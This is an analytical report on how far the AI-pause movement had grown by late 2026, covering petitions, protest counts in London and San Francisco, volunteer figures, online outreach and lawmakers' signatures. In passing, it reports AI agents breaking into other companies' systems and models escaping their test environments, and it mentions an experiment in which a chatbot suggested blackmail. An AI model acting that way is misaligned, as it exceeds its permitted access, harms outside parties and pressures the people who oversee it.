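On 21 July, a week before the staff letter, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face and attacked a second company, Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The latest dated count for the Statement on Superintelligence is from 26 July, five days after the disclosure, and there is no count from just before it. The statement gained about 6,400 names between the end of October and 26 July, so the disclosure can't have brought in more than that by then, and probably brought in far fewer. It is unknown whether signatures rose in September, when PauseAI's sign-ups jumped.

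The staff letter has no signature count from before the disclosure. It gained 190 names between 28 July and 2 August, but press coverage and the companies' support are enough to explain the increase. Some signers evidently had the hack in mind, since McCoy wrote that "recent events" had shown that research on making AI behave as intended needed more resources. If the organisers were already collecting names before 21 July, their records would show whether people signed faster afterwards, but the organisers haven't published those records.

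Even if the Statement on Superintelligence gained no signatures after the incidents, people may have responded to them by signing a newer letter instead. In October 2026, 400 scientists from 34 countries signed a letter asking for an international body to oversee advanced AI, according to iXBT's *400 учёных потребовали международного надзора за продвинутыми ИИ-моделями* (2026). They also asked for a register of serious security incidents and for companies to cut models off from outside networks during testing. A University of Toronto professor said that models breaking out of their test environments had directly prompted the letter. Hinton and Bengio signed it too, but they had already signed the Statement on Superintelligence, so they could not add to its count.

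## Protest turnout in London and San Francisco

Marching takes more commitment than signing a petition because it takes most of an afternoon and the marcher's photo may appear in a newspaper. But nobody registers marchers the way the Future of Life Institute registers signers, so turnout figures are estimates. AI protests have also been so small that an error of 100 people can make growth look like decline. The estimates show clear growth in London between 2023 and February 2026, but later ones are too vague to show whether turnout there is still growing. In San Francisco, turnout has both risen and fallen.

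### London

PauseAI's first protest, in Brussels in May 2023, attracted "only a handful" of people, according to Intelligibberish's *Anti-AI Protest Movement Grows* (2026). Only two people came to the first London protest that year, outside Google DeepMind's office, according to Foot's *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (2026). They were the organiser and Joseph Miller, who now directs PauseAI UK. In May 2024, PauseAI protested in 14 cities before an AI summit in Seoul. About 20 people came to the London protest, outside the government's science department, according to ReadWrite's *'Pause AI' protestors are fighting to put AI development on hold* (2024).

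PauseAI UK has published a chart of its turnout. A commenter who went through the figures thought attendance was about the same in November 2023 and May 2024, dipped in February 2025, and reached about 75 in June 2025, when the group returned to DeepMind.

The joint march with Pull the Plug on 28 February 2026 was several times larger. PauseAI and Transformer both put it at about 300 people, and Pull the Plug claimed 500 over the whole day. In Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), a volunteer for the climate group wrote that she had marched with "thousands of other people", an exaggeration that would be at least four times Pull the Plug's figure. Milad Haghani, who studies crowds at the University of Melbourne, told Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, that both sides of politics tend to exaggerate the size of their rallies, though he was discussing a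 much bigger London rally unrelated to AI. PauseAI UK used the lower of the organisers' two figures in February.

On 21 November 2026, PauseAI UK marched from near the BBC's offices in central London to Downing Street. News' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026) reported "hundreds" of marchers, as did Yeni Şafak, a Turkish newspaper. The reports share some wording, and Yeni Şafak's quotations come from the Anadolu news agency, so they probably rely on one estimate. Both also repeat the February figure of "more than 300" in words that match PauseAI's press release, so its appearance in all three places is not evidence of three separate counts.

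| Date and place | Organiser and demand | Organisers' count | Press count |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023, Brussels | PauseAI, for a pause | None | A handful (Intelligibberish) |
| 2023, Google DeepMind | PauseAI UK, for a pause | 2 (Foot) | None |
| November 2023, London | PauseAI UK, for a pause | About 20, on the commenter's reading | None |
| 13 May 2024, science department | PauseAI, for a pause | None | About 20 (ReadWrite) |
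| June 2025, Google DeepMind | PauseAI UK | About 75, on the commenter's reading | A few dozen (Transformer) |
| 28 February 2026, King's Cross | PauseAI UK, Pull the Plug and others, for company heads to back a pause | More than 300 (PauseAI); 500 over the day (Pull the Plug) | About 300 at the peak (Transformer) |
| 15 September 2026, Downing Street | PauseAI UK, for a halt to the next generation of AI | None | None |
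| 21 November 2026, BBC to Downing Street | PauseAI UK, for tighter regulation and a pause | None | Hundreds (A News) |

Formosa Deportiva's repost of the Guardian report also mentions hundreds of people rallying outside the London headquarters of Palantir, a data-analysis company, in early October 2026. It is unclear who organised that rally or whether the people there wanted a pause, so it is not in the table. No London AI protest since February seems to have a published count above 500.

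### San Francisco

San Francisco had small AI protests before Michaël Trazzi's campaign, Stop the AI Race. In late July 2025, about 25 people from a separate group called Stop AI protested outside OpenAI's offices, according to Protagon's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which cites The Times of London. Trazzi's first march, in March 2026, drew about eight times as many, based on the "nearly 200 people" he reported on X. He called it the biggest AI safety protest in American history. Dada (2026) gives the same number in *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause*, but it probably came from Trazzi.

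There are four published estimates of turnout at the march on Saturday 11 July. Hunter (2026), who covered it on the spot for the local news site Mission Local, wrote of "hundreds" in *Photos*. The writer Robin Sloan, who took part, put the crowd in the "low hundreds" in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* took its figure from the San Francisco Chronicle. Financial Express (2026) reported about 400, but it is unclear who counted them. The estimates from people who were there fit a crowd of 200 or 300 better than one of 400.

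Turnout doubled in less than four months, between March and July, if the July estimate of 400 people is right, but it hardly changed if the estimate of slightly more than 200 is right.

Turnout then fell sharply. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, reported about two dozen protesters on 17 September, and Africanews reported dozens. The day before, the organiser Max Blair had told KTVU (2026), a local television station, that "we hope to see many people out there tomorrow". He had reason to be hopeful, since Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic about a week earlier and volunteers were joining PauseAI in record numbers. But the protest began at nine on a Thursday morning, which may have kept some people away.

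Turnout was also low at another weekday protest, the walkout organised by Irreplaceable on Tuesday 20 October, when about two dozen people came to OpenAI's offices, according to KQED. Many of the July marchers were presumably at work during the September protest, so its low turnout is poor evidence that support had fallen since July.

The San Francisco march on Saturday 14 November is a better comparison. About 150 people took part, according to *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera*, a report by the news agency AFP published in La Nación. That was fewer than Trazzi had counted in March.

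| Date | Organiser and demand | Organisers' count | Press or participant's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late July 2025 | Stop AI, for a stop to AI development | None | About 25 (Protagon, citing The Times) |
| March 2026 | Stop the AI Race, for company heads to commit to pausing if the others do | Nearly 200 (Trazzi) | Nearly 200 (Dada) |
| 11 July 2026 | Stop the AI Race, same demand | None | Over 200 (Hindustan Times); low hundreds (Sloan); hundreds (Hunter); about 400 (Financial Express) |
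| 17 September 2026 | Stop the AI Race, for a pause and a global treaty | None | About two dozen (Torrez); dozens (Africanews) |
| 20 October 2026 | Irreplaceable, for a freeze and action by Congress | None | About two dozen (KQED) |
| 14 November 2026 | Stop the AI Race, for a US-China treaty banning superintelligence | None | About 150 (La Nación) |

Protesters also gathered outside Anthropic's San Francisco offices after the company's stock market debut, according to Africanews' *US* (2026), but there is no count of them.

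Total turnout may have grown even if the San Francisco crowd shrank, because the campaigns also protested in other places. On 14 November, Stop the AI Race held protests in about 20 cities, and an organiser in Paris counted about 100 people there. San Francisco and Paris together had about 250, more than the march in March, and nobody has published a total for the other cities. Nobody has published a total for Irreplaceable's walkout across 50 American cities and campuses either. If each place had drawn two dozen people, about 1,200 would have taken part, far more than at any single march in the tables.

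### Peaks, sign-up pages and coalitions

Pull the Plug's whole-day figure of 500 for February includes people who attended only the assembly after the march. Even without them, 500 different people could pass through a crowd that stayed at 300 all day, if each stayed for three-fifths of the time on average. According to Miller, PauseAI UK's figures tend to be peak crowd sizes. Comparing the 75 people of June 2025 with the 500 of February would therefore make the growth look larger than it was.

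Miller described even the estimate of 300 as highly uncertain. People arrive and leave at different times, and by February the crowd was too big for anyone to see all of it from one place. Someone counting everyone who passed a fixed point on the route could have produced a much more accurate number.

Sign-up pages offer a check on these estimates, but they can also be misleading. For the June 2025 protest, more than 100 people signed up and about 75 came, a turnout rate of at most 75%. For the February march, the commenter found 227 sign-ups on PauseAI's page. A turnout of 300 would be 132% of that number, which is possible because Pull the Plug had its own sign-up page. If PauseAI's supporters turned up at the June rate, about 170 of the marchers had registered with PauseAI. The count also depends on when someone checks the page, and PauseAI's at one point listed only 24 people as going.

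Assigning marchers to a group is even harder. Intelligibberish lists five organisations in the February coalition: PauseAI, Pull the Plug, Mad Youth Organise, Blaksox and Assemble. Transformer reports that the march was also supported by Global Action Plan, which helped to coordinate protests against data centres that weekend. PauseAI UK first wrote that it and Pull the Plug had equal numbers at the march, which suggests about 150 each. Miller later called 150 a slight underestimate for PauseAI, because it had more sign-ups and many people had come for both groups. If both groups count those people, their totals will add up to more than the whole crowd.

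Not all the marchers wanted what the organisers had announced. A musician suggested to Transformer's reporter that governments license legitimate uses of AI, which is different from pausing frontier development. Narrowing the demand does not fully solve this problem. Sloan joined the July march in San Francisco because it had a single demand that companies could conceivably meet, and he would have stayed away from a vaguer protest against AI. But other marchers complained about rents, job cuts and the environment, according to Financial Express.

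By late 2026 the groups in the London coalition were holding separate marches. Pull the Plug scheduled one for 5 December, two weeks after PauseAI UK's, and both were to start at the BBC. Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* has a form that lets supporters choose a bloc, such as climate, trade union or student. Its *Let People Control AI* invites anyone concerned about the effects of AI and offers pay-what-you-can bus places. A big crowd on 5 December would show how many people a broad coalition can reach, but not how many of them want a pause.

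### Does attendance double every seven months?

PauseAI UK claims that attendance at its protests has grown very roughly exponentially, doubling about every seven months. In September 2026 Miller told Foot that the group had followed "an exponential curve mimicking the curve of AI". To explain this growth, PauseAI UK assumes that each person needs a certain amount of evidence before taking superhuman AI seriously, and that more people will have seen that much evidence as AI systems improve.

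If attendance doubles every seven months, a protest that starts with N0 people should have this many after t months:

N(t) = N0 × 2^(t/7)

The February march had about 300 people. If turnout doubles every seven months, it grows by a factor of 2^(9/7), or about 2.44, in nine months, so a march in late November would have about 730 people.

The actual count for 21 November was "hundreds", which could mean 730 people or 300. A crowd of 300 would mean no growth since February. Neither report describes the November march as larger than February's, although both mention the February figure. This weakly suggests that attendance had not more than doubled. PauseAI UK had hoped its next big protest would be at least twice the size of February's, so it had good reason to count carefully.

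Starting from 300 may also be wrong. If most of Pull the Plug's supporters were waiting until December to protest, the fair comparison is with the roughly 150 people who marched for PauseAI in February. The same formula then predicts about 370 people in November, which is equally consistent with "hundreds".

The commenter made a similar objection to the original claim. He argued that about half of the February marchers came through Pull the Plug, so the number marching specifically for a pause had gone from 20 to 20 to 40 to 150, which was "not clearly a 7-months doubling". He had just put the June 2025 protest at about 75, but he apparently used 40 for it in this series without explaining why. He warned that he had written the comment quickly. Transformer's "few dozen" could fit either number.

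Miller replied that the objections were "basically valid" and that he hadn't meant anyone to take seven months seriously as a specific number. He maintained that the protests were growing and that the growth was speeding up.

The doubling time between two protests is the number of months between them, multiplied by ln 2 and divided by ln(N2/N1), where N1 and N2 are the sizes of the earlier and later crowds. All the periods measured below end in February 2026.

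| Starting protest | Months to February 2026 | Doubling time if 150 came for a pause | Doubling time if all 300 did |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023, 20 people | 27 | 9.3 months | 6.9 months |
| May 2024, 20 people | 21 | 7.2 months | 5.4 months |
| June 2025, 40 people | 8 | 4.2 months | 2.8 months |
| June 2025, 75 people | 8 | 8.0 months | 4.0 months |

Two of the eight doubling times are close to seven months, but the others range from less than three to more than nine. Starting in May 2024 instead of November 2023 shortens the doubling time by about a fifth, although both protests drew 20 people. Starting with the two men outside DeepMind in 2023 would give a doubling time of around four months. With so few protests, the choice of starting point affects the estimate about as much as the growth itself does.

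These differences become large when projected forward. PauseAI UK imagines a march of a million people in Westminster. A crowd of 300 that doubled every seven months would reach a million near the end of 2032, while a crowd of 150 that doubled every 9.3 months would take until the end of 2035. The group doesn't expect to get there by steady growth alone. Its scenario includes an AI catastrophe that alarms millions of people into protesting much sooner.

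The February 2025 dip doesn't fit well with the theory that growth follows AI progress, because AI had improved since May 2024 but fewer people came. Miller said he had been busy and had put far less work into organising, and that attendance always depends strongly on that work. (The dip also contradicts his statement in PauseAI's press release a year later that "Every protest we hold is bigger than the last".) If he is right about the work, the chart partly reflects how much effort PauseAI UK put into each protest. San Francisco's weekday protest in September also suggests that AI developments alone don't determine turnout, since it failed to attract a crowd despite very alarming news.

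Miller's main point still holds. Even by the commenter's lower figures, the number of people marching for a pause in London grew more than sevenfold between November 2023 and February 2026. PauseAI UK can reasonably claim fast growth up to that date, but it can't reliably use that growth rate to predict later turnout.

### The hunger strikes of 2025

A few activists went on hunger strike outside AI companies' offices in 2025. Trazzi, one of them, fasted outside Google DeepMind's London office to demand a freeze on AI development. He first gained attention through the strike, according to Financial Express, which was still mentioning it in July 2026. The hunger strikes would rank near the bottom of the tables above by headcount. They reached people through press coverage, which nobody seems to have counted.

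The attention may have helped Trazzi gather nearly 200 people in San Francisco the following March, but other factors may also have contributed. He had already made a documentary about a proposed Californian AI law, and Dada reports that members of PauseAI and of QuitGPT, a campaign to give up AI tools, joined the march. The organisers could also cite claims that Anthropic had just dropped an earlier commitment to pause under certain conditions.

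The protests are also hard to connect with what the companies did. According to Dada, none of the three companies that Trazzi's marchers visited in March responded publicly. In January, a Bloomberg journalist asked Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis about a collective pause, and he answered "I think so." The large marches can't have caused that answer, because they had not happened yet. The hunger strike outside his office had already happened, but he was replying to a direct question and may have held the view for years.

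Anthropic had moved even closer to the marchers' position before they arrived in July. Sloan quotes a post in which the Anthropic Institute, part of the company, said it expected Anthropic to slow down or temporarily pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Trazzi's group was asking company heads for nearly the same promise, so if Anthropic's chief executive had made that promise after the march, it would have been weak evidence that the marchers had persuaded him.

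## Members, volunteers, pledges and online audiences

Between marches, campaigns rely on members, volunteers, subscribers and viewers. Some published figures for these groups are stocks, which count the people involved at one moment, and others are flows, which count arrivals over a period. A campaign can have a large flow and a small stock if people leave as fast as they arrive.

### PauseAI's members and volunteers

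In mid-2026, PauseAI had more than fifteen national groups, and about 200 people a month were applying to volunteer, according to da Rui and Fournes. Its French branch had more than 100 paying members. The group and member figures are totals at one point in time, while the application figure is a monthly rate. None of these figures covers PauseAI US.

If PauseAI's size were steady, its number of active volunteers would equal the number who start each month multiplied by the average number of months they stay. Suppose half of the 200 monthly applicants start. PauseAI would then have 300 active volunteers if they stayed for three months on average, and 2,400 if they stayed for two years. The share who start and the lengths of stay are made up, because da Rui and Fournes don't report them. Half may be too high, since da Rui and Fournes also write that newcomers were arriving faster than the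 federation could take them in.

Retention is the most important missing number. The number of people who volunteered in the past month and the share of first-time attendees who come to a second event would be nearly as useful. About 80 people from fifteen countries attended PauseCon Brussels, a training conference, and within weeks some of them had founded a Belgian branch, but it is unknown how many of the 80 were still active six months later. The German branch tracks its local groups with a table of performance indicators, so it may already have some of this data.

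When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, 681 people signed up that week, more than three months' worth of applications at the earlier rate. But if most of them never came to a meeting, the number of active volunteers hardly changed.

The number of paying members in France is PauseAI's most reliable figure, because people who lose interest usually stop paying. The French branch employs its own staff and opened ten local groups between December and mid-2026, but it is still small. Even if every paying member belonged to one of the new groups, 100 members would average only ten per group.

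PauseAI spent less than $600,000 between 2023 and mid-2026. That figure excludes a lot of unpaid work, including two years of full-time work by Fournes. Da Rui and Fournes wrote that PauseAI needed at least $300,000 a year to keep its executive team and about $1 million a year to grow as planned, and that its existing money would run out in October 2026. Dividing the $600,000 by the number of volunteers wouldn't give a meaningful cost per volunteer, because the money also paid for conferences and petitions.

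### ControlAI's mailing list and messages

ControlAI has a much larger audience, with more than 200,000 mailing list subscribers by May 2026, about a quarter of them in Britain and the rest in the United States, as lgonza reports in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. Members of Torchbearer Community wrote the post. That group works with ControlAI, and some of ControlAI's staff are among its founders. There is no published figure for how many subscribers still open the emails.

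Between December 2024 and January 2026, more than 30,000 people used ControlAI's online tools to send over 160,000 messages to American and British lawmakers, according to ControlAI (2026). That is about five messages each. Since an American can write to two senators and a representative in one sitting, the number of people is a better measure of reach than the number of messages.

A later page on ControlAI's American work lists over 195,000 messages but not the number of senders. If this total includes the same kinds of messages as the earlier one, supporters sent about 35,000 more after January. It might instead include only American messages, in which case the increase was larger.

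Dividing the 30,000 people by the 200,000 subscribers does not give a reliable estimate of the share of the list that had written to a lawmaker. The two counts are from different months, and while many people may have joined the list by using the tool, others may have used it without joining.

Roughly 50,000 British subscribers had sent over 10,000 emails, and lgonza estimates that these emails alone persuaded five to ten parliamentarians to sign ControlAI's statement, which would be one signature for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. Estimates that connect messages to a result are rare, but the post does not explain how anyone separated the emails' influence from that of ControlAI's other work. There is also little outside research to check the estimate against. *Talking to Congress*, a post on contacting lawmakers, found little that directly measures whether constituents' messages work, but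 general agreement that they probably do in some circumstances.

Campaign totals also count actions that take different amounts of effort. PauseAI France estimates that its campaign about AI and jobs produced over 1,000 emails, and PauseAI US has logged over 1,000 phone calls. Calling a congressional office takes more nerve than sending an email from a ready-made form, so a thousand calls may reflect stronger commitment from supporters than a thousand ControlAI messages.

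### Paid promotion

ControlAI gets far more views from videos it sponsors on YouTube than from its own channel. All the channel's videos together received just over 8,000 views in 2025 and early 2026, according to *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), a Washington Post report republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer. One paid collaboration with a YouTube creator drew 1.6 million views, and a sponsored episode of the science show SciShow drew 1.8 million.

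The report does not give the price of either video, so their cost per view is unknown. ControlAI also describes 14 collaborations with creators who have over 20 million subscribers in total. That figure is even harder to use than view counts, because many people subscribe to several of these channels and most subscribers don't watch every video.

The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects through a programme for AI safety content. The programme's application form lists a planned budget of $100,000 a month. At that rate, the institute would spend as much on content in six months as PauseAI spent in total over three years.

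Sponsors also pay for views of videos with quite different messages. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme for about a dozen creators, required 60% of their output to be about AI's effects on society, which could mean job losses as well as extinction. Hank Green, SciShow's star, told the Post that he leaned towards thinking it silly to believe AI would kill us. His viewers heard about the subject from someone they trust who does not share ControlAI's main belief.

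Even unpaid views can depend on a video's title. Drew Spartz, who runs the YouTube channel Species, made a video about an experiment in which an Anthropic chatbot suggested it might resort to blackmail. The video did poorly until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail in Anthropic's paper. It then reached 10 million views. That increase doesn't reflect a matching rise in public concern about AI.

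### The cost of a viewer minute

A view may last three seconds or an hour, so some funders prefer to count watch time. Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, tried to estimate how much useful attention each channel gets for a dollar. Chen works at Manifund, which funds such videos, and Abramovitch helps to choose its grants. Their formula is:

Quality-adjusted viewer minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

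Qa is the quality of the audience and equals 1 for a person picked at random from the world. Qf is how well the video gets an important message across, with the average video by Robert Miles, an early AI safety YouTuber, set at 1. Qm runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the message matches the one the evaluator wants to spread. Abramovitch and Chen divide the result by the cost of the videos, including an estimate for unpaid time, minus any revenue from advertising and sponsors.

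For Miles, they started with 31.6 million viewer minutes and a cost of about $1 million over ten years, which gives 31.6 minutes per dollar. They gave his audience a weight of 12 and evidently left the other weights at 1, so the adjusted figure was about 379 (31.6 × 12).

Miles replied that his actual watch time was 46.4 million minutes. He added an estimated 97.3 million minutes for his appearances on Computerphile, a computer science channel, and thought he had received only about $300,000 in grants.

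| Version of the estimate | Viewer minutes | Cost | Minutes per dollar | Adjusted by 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.6 million | $1 million | 32 | 379 |
| Miles's real watch time | 46.4 million | $1 million | 46 | 557 |
| With Computerphile | 143.7 million | $1 million | 144 | 1,724 |
| With Computerphile, grants only | 143.7 million | $300,000 | 479 | 5,747 |

The highest estimate is fifteen times the lowest, although all of them use the same quality weights. The last row is too favourable because it counts Miles's unpaid years as free and omits whatever Computerphile spent. Chen explained that the $1 million was meant to include income Miles had given up. The third row's cost figure is more defensible, although it also omits Computerphile's spending.

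Abramovitch and Chen conclude that good channels produce roughly 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar, compared with about 8 minutes per dollar for paying YouTube to promote a video. Only the first figure is weighted for quality, so the two aren't directly comparable. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* gives a fairer comparison, an unweighted figure of about 120 minutes per dollar for making videos, which is still about 15 times the figure for promotion.

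### Objections to the quality weights

Abramovitch set Miles's audience weight partly by asking roughly 50 people which AI safety creators they watched. Everyone named Miles first, and three said they worked in AI safety because of him. This is decent evidence that Miles recruits researchers. But a campaign for an AI treaty needs voters, so it has no obvious reason to value one of his viewers twelve times as much as a random person.

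The message weight also depends on the evaluator. Abramovitch gives the example of someone who most wants viewers to take up careers in AI safety and would assign a Qm of 0.5 to a video calling for a pause. PauseAI would presumably assign the same video a 1. Both would be using the formula correctly, but they could rank the same channels in opposite orders.

Michaël Trazzi, who later founded Stop the AI Race, had a personal interest in the weights because his own channels scored badly. His TikTok clips scored 18 adjusted minutes per dollar. He replied that the estimate of his watch time was about ten times too low and that his costs were $8,000, not $24,000, which gave a score of 389. Abramovitch insisted on counting Trazzi's unpaid weeks and thought the cost should be $26,000. With Trazzi's watch time and Abramovitch's cost, the score is about 120.

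Trazzi also disputed the clips' overall quality weight of 0.1. He first argued for 2, then for 1 after Neel Nanda, another commenter, doubted that people scrolling through TikTok take in much of what they watch. A weight of 1 would raise the figure from 389 to nearly 3,900. A funder could therefore defend any figure from 18 to 3,900 for the same clips, depending on whose inputs they believed.

Counting minutes also favours long videos. Jeff Kaufman, commenting on the post, said he would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour. The hour-long video would still score higher, with 240 million viewer minutes to 200 million. Michael Dickens, who suspected that a viewer's hundredth minute matters far less than the first, recalculated the ranking by views per dollar. Trazzi's TikTok clips came first with 217, while Miles had 7. Abramovitch answered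 that people rarely act because of a one-minute video. That is plausible, but his formula doesn't measure action either.

The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, which promotes awareness of AI risk mostly through newspapers and magazines, suggested measuring how many people change their minds. In its surveys, an average of 22% of people lastingly changed their minds about whether AI is an existential risk after seeing one of its articles or videos. It estimates that it has converted about 1.8 million people. The surveys are an improvement on counting views, but the total relies mostly on newspapers' circulation figures, and many people who receive a newspaper never read a given article. The founder admitted that the audience estimates might be high.

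### Pledges

QuitGPT, a boycott of ChatGPT that began in January 2026, has claimed more participants than any other AI campaign. Its organisers were angry that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to a group supporting Donald Trump, according to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*. An early count showed 17,000 sign-ups. After OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on a classified network, the campaign was claiming 1.5 million people by 2 March (Farrant, 2026, *'Cancel ChatGPT'*), and soon 2.5 million.

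The total counts several kinds of action. A person could cancel a subscription, promise to stop using the app or share news of the boycott, according to FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*. A commenter under *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting ChatGPT* noticed that only one of the several boxes on the sign-up form was for people who had cancelled, and that ticking any of them seemed to count. According to the blog TechRounder, the campaign's website described the 2.5 million as an estimate combining sign-ups on the site, social media shares and figures on app use.

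Someone who signed QuitGPT's form, posted about it and deleted the ChatGPT app could count three times, unless the organisers could match the records. Including app data causes a worse problem, because the total could then include users who deleted ChatGPT over the Pentagon deal and had never heard of QuitGPT. Some of the growth from 17,000 may also have come from adding shares and app data to a total that had previously counted only sign-ups.

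Others who repeated the number soon dropped its qualifications. The Business Standard's *Over 2.5m users boycott ChatGPT after OpenAI-Pentagon deal* reported both that 2.5 million users had pledged to boycott ChatGPT and that they had already left it. The campaign claimed only 1.5 million cancelled subscriptions, according to MediaPost's *#QuitGPT Is A Real Protest*. *Raving Against the Machine*, an article on the movement, later credited it with persuading over four million people to cancel.

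Independent evidence suggests that many people did leave. American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295% after the Pentagon deal and downloads fell by 13%, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*. The 295% can't be converted into a number of people without the usual number of uninstalls, and it combines the effect of the boycott with that of the news. Even if all 2.5 million had been regular users who left, they would have been about 0.3% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users. QuitGPT's complaints were mainly about political donations and military contracts, so its total is weak evidence of support for an AI pause.

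PauseAI France collected pledges from candidates in municipal elections. Da Rui and Fournes report that the campaign drew national press coverage, but they don't say how many candidates the branch asked, how many signed or how many won. By contrast, the Palestine Solidarity Campaign reported that its 2025 pledge for British councillors gained 1,152 signatures in two months, which lgonza puts at about 6.8% of all councillors. PauseAI France would need to publish similar figures before anyone could judge its campaign. What the winners did in office would matter even more, though town councils have little power over frontier AI.

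Pledges from voters are easier to collect but often lead to no further action. Greenpeace's Climate Vote campaign in Britain gathered 223,737 pledges with 2,500 trained volunteers, and its supporters sent 10,315 emails to candidates. Even if every email came from a different person who had pledged, fewer than one in twenty pledgers emailed a candidate.

### From a view to a repeated action

In *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* (2025), Trazzi proposed counting the actions that follow from each view. His best example was a video on the YouTube channel Siliconversations, devoted entirely to urging viewers to email their representatives through ControlAI's tool. It led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least 2.5 emails per 100 views. A collaboration between ControlAI and the animation channel Rational Animations had 1.4 million views but, Trazzi believed from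 talking to both organisations, led to many fewer emails, which would put its rate below 0.14 per 100 views.

The table below applies these two rates to a million views each. The assumed rates only illustrate how the steps fit together.

| Step | Video built around the request | General video | Where the rate comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | Chosen for illustration |
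| Visitors to the email tool | 23,500 | Under 1,300 | Assumed: one visitor in five sends something |
| Emails sent | 25,000 | Under 1,400 | Published: Trazzi |
| People who sent them | 4,700 | Under 260 | Assumed: 5.3 emails each, the average in ControlAI's totals |
| People who act again within six months | 470 | Under 26 | Assumed: one sender in ten |

The first column is probably too optimistic. Siliconversations was a fairly small channel at the time, and its regular viewers may have been unusually willing to help. A video that reached a million people would have a less devoted audience and probably a lower rate.

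The last row depends on an invented repeat rate. If half the senders acted again instead of a tenth, the first video would produce 2,350 repeat participants instead of 470. ControlAI could probably replace this assumption with a real number by counting how many people had written on two different dates, since its tool evidently records both messages and the people who send them.

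## Lawmakers' signatures in the British Parliament

In December 2024, ControlAI's staff began contacting British lawmakers they had never met, offering a briefing on superintelligence and asking them to sign the group's statement. By 5 May 2026, 125 politicians had signed, according to lgonza. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Lawmakers' signatures are easier to follow up than the public's because speeches, amendments and bills are recorded.

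The statement is milder than ControlAI's aim of prohibiting superintelligence. Its signers note that Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads have called extinction risk a global priority, and warn that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security. They ask Britain to deliver on "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". The statement mentions neither a ban nor a pause, and Labour MPs who signed it were asking a Labour government to keep its promise. The 125 signatures therefore measure support for regulation, and some signers may oppose a ban.

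### Who counts in the conversion rate

ControlAI's conversion rate is about 48.5%. This is the share of politicians who went on to sign, among those who came to a meeting and did not already support the campaign. It excludes politicians who signed by email without a meeting or in person before the meeting started.

lgonza also writes that the 125 signatures came from more than 160 meetings. If every signature had come from a meeting, the rate would be about 78%. At 48.5%, 160 meetings would produce only about 78 signatures, so about 47 of the signers must have signed without a briefing or before it began. ControlAI's subscribers may have won over five to ten of those with their emails. The rest, perhaps 40 people, apparently needed little more than an invitation. This is a rough estimate, because it is unknown how many of the meetings were with politicians who had yet to decide.

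The 160 meetings were probably with about 160 different people. ControlAI had briefed 279 lawmakers worldwide by March 2026, over 100 of them in Canada and Germany. Subtracting those and the 18 members of the US Congress whom lgonza mentions leaves about 160 in Britain.

A bigger problem is that politicians chose whether to accept a meeting. ControlAI writes that it approached all of the roughly 1,700 British lawmakers, including those in the devolved legislatures. If 160 accepted and 78 of those signed, about 49% of the politicians briefed signed, but under 5% of those approached did. ControlAI has not published how many refused or never replied.

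Suppose that 80 lawmakers were already worried about superintelligence before ControlAI wrote to them, and that all 80 accepted a meeting, as did 80 others who were only curious. If the worried ones signed and the curious ones didn't, the conversion rate would be 50% even though nobody had changed their mind. The campaign would still have had an effect, since the signatories might never have stated their view publicly unless asked. But it would be wrong to expect half of the remaining 1,540 lawmakers to sign after a briefing.

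ControlAI writes that it often meets lawmakers who have never heard of the risks and who leave as supporters. If so, at least some briefings change minds. ControlAI could measure how many do by asking each lawmaker the same two questions before and after the meeting.

Inviting politicians in random order would have been a better test. ControlAI had about three advisers working on Parliament, so it couldn't brief everyone at once. It could have compared everyone it invited early with everyone it had not yet invited, counting how many in each group had raised superintelligence in Parliament. The early group would have to include politicians who refused, because leaving them out would bring back the selection problem.

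Sign-ups have also slowed. ControlAI passed 100 supporters in the week of 11 December 2025, according to California Insider, after about a year of work. It then added at most 25 more in the nearly five months to 5 May, so the monthly rate fell from about eight to about five. The most receptive politicians may have signed first, or the staff may have been busy with the debates and amendments described below.

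### The comparison with eight other campaigns

In 2026, lgonza's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, compared ControlAI's sign-ups with those of eight other British campaigns. The authors disclosed their ties to ControlAI, let it comment on a draft and invited criticism.

They chose the eight for variety in method, size, political setting and what each campaign asked politicians to do. All were well known and fairly successful. Leaving out failures makes the test harder for ControlAI, but it also means the eight can't show how a typical campaign performs. Two are of little use here, because the Palestine Solidarity Campaign sought pledges from local councillors and Greenpeace sought them from voters.

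The table below gives the other six. The yearly rates are simple averages over each campaign's whole period, and the last column counts only members of the House of Commons.

| Campaign | Politicians | Period | All per year | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125, including about 46 MPs | 16 months | 94 | About 35 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 192 MPs and 54 peers | 5.5 years | 45 | 35 |
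| People's Pledge, for a referendum on EU membership | 87 MPs | 12 months | 87 | 87 |
| The Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 118 | 118 |
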